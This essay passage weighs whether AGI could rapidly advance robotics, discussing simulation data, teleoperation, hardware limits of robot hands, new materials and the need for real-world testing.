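One way AI could help is by improving simulation. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes simulation as the cheapest robot-specific data to scale up, but people still have to script skills, label data or give demonstrations. AI that programs well could do much of this work. *SkillWeaver* lists several systems that already use AI models to create tasks or write programs for simulated robots, and *DemoFoundry* (2026) uses coding agents to produce photorealistic robot data.

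AI might also not need special training to control robots. A reader of Inference Magazine's article pointed out that people can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot remotely in hours. An AI much more capable than people should be able to do the same, and it could then do every job that a skilled operator can do through a robot. The reader thinks remotely operated robots are already more capable and easier to mass-produce than most people assume.

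This objection is persuasive for jobs like tidying a house or carrying parts. It is less persuasive for fitting an O-ring, because operators today work without touch and with little precision. Unlike these operators, an AI could receive a robot's sensor readings directly, without a headset and hand controls, but it couldn't use sensors the robot doesn't have. A large model would also be too slow to control each movement, so it would have to train or program a faster one.

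How much AGI would help therefore depends on whether robots are limited by their intelligence or their hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say the limit is intelligence. Their company makes control models, so they have an interest in that answer, but the gear-assembly and printer-refilling tests also showed that robot bodies could do more than older models had achieved with them.

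An article in Inference Magazine argues that hardware limits what robots can do. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could hold 9 kilograms and the Shadow dexterous hand could hold 4. Two robot hands it mentions had 17 and 94 touch sensors, a tiny fraction of the number of receptors in a human hand. AgiBot has since announced a hand with cameras in its fingertips, so these sensor counts may understate what is now possible.

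Better robot hands may need new materials. The British research agency ARIA is funding work on several, including a skin that conducts more electricity under pressure and artificial muscles to replace motors. AI could suggest materials and model how they behave, but researchers would still have to make samples and test how well they survive a month of hard use.

Suppose a new robot hand takes a month to build and a month to test, and the designers need six versions. Even if AI finished each design instantly, the work would take a year. Better designs might reduce this to three versions and six months, and researchers could test several at once. These delays are short compared with the decades some roboticists expect, but they would rule out a solution within days of AGI.

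Control software also needs physical tests. Researchers can check an improved language model entirely on a computer, but *The Robot Data Factory* argues that simulation and offline predictions are not enough to judge a robot. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more broadly that automating AI research will not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields, because AI also needs data from use in the real world.

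Robots could collect that data quickly once they were useful enough to sell. If the nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 each worked ten hours a day, they would record nearly 250,000 hours daily, more than 12 times the estimated total of public robot data. But most of those hours would show the same few jobs, and robots would still need to encounter rare faults.

Another reader of Inference Magazine's article expects people to remain necessary for a substantial time after superintelligent AI appears. At first there would be too few robots, and their bodies would not be good enough, so people would build the factories and carry out the physical research. Better robots would then drive a feedback loop like the one in chip production, including research on robots, until it no longer needed people.
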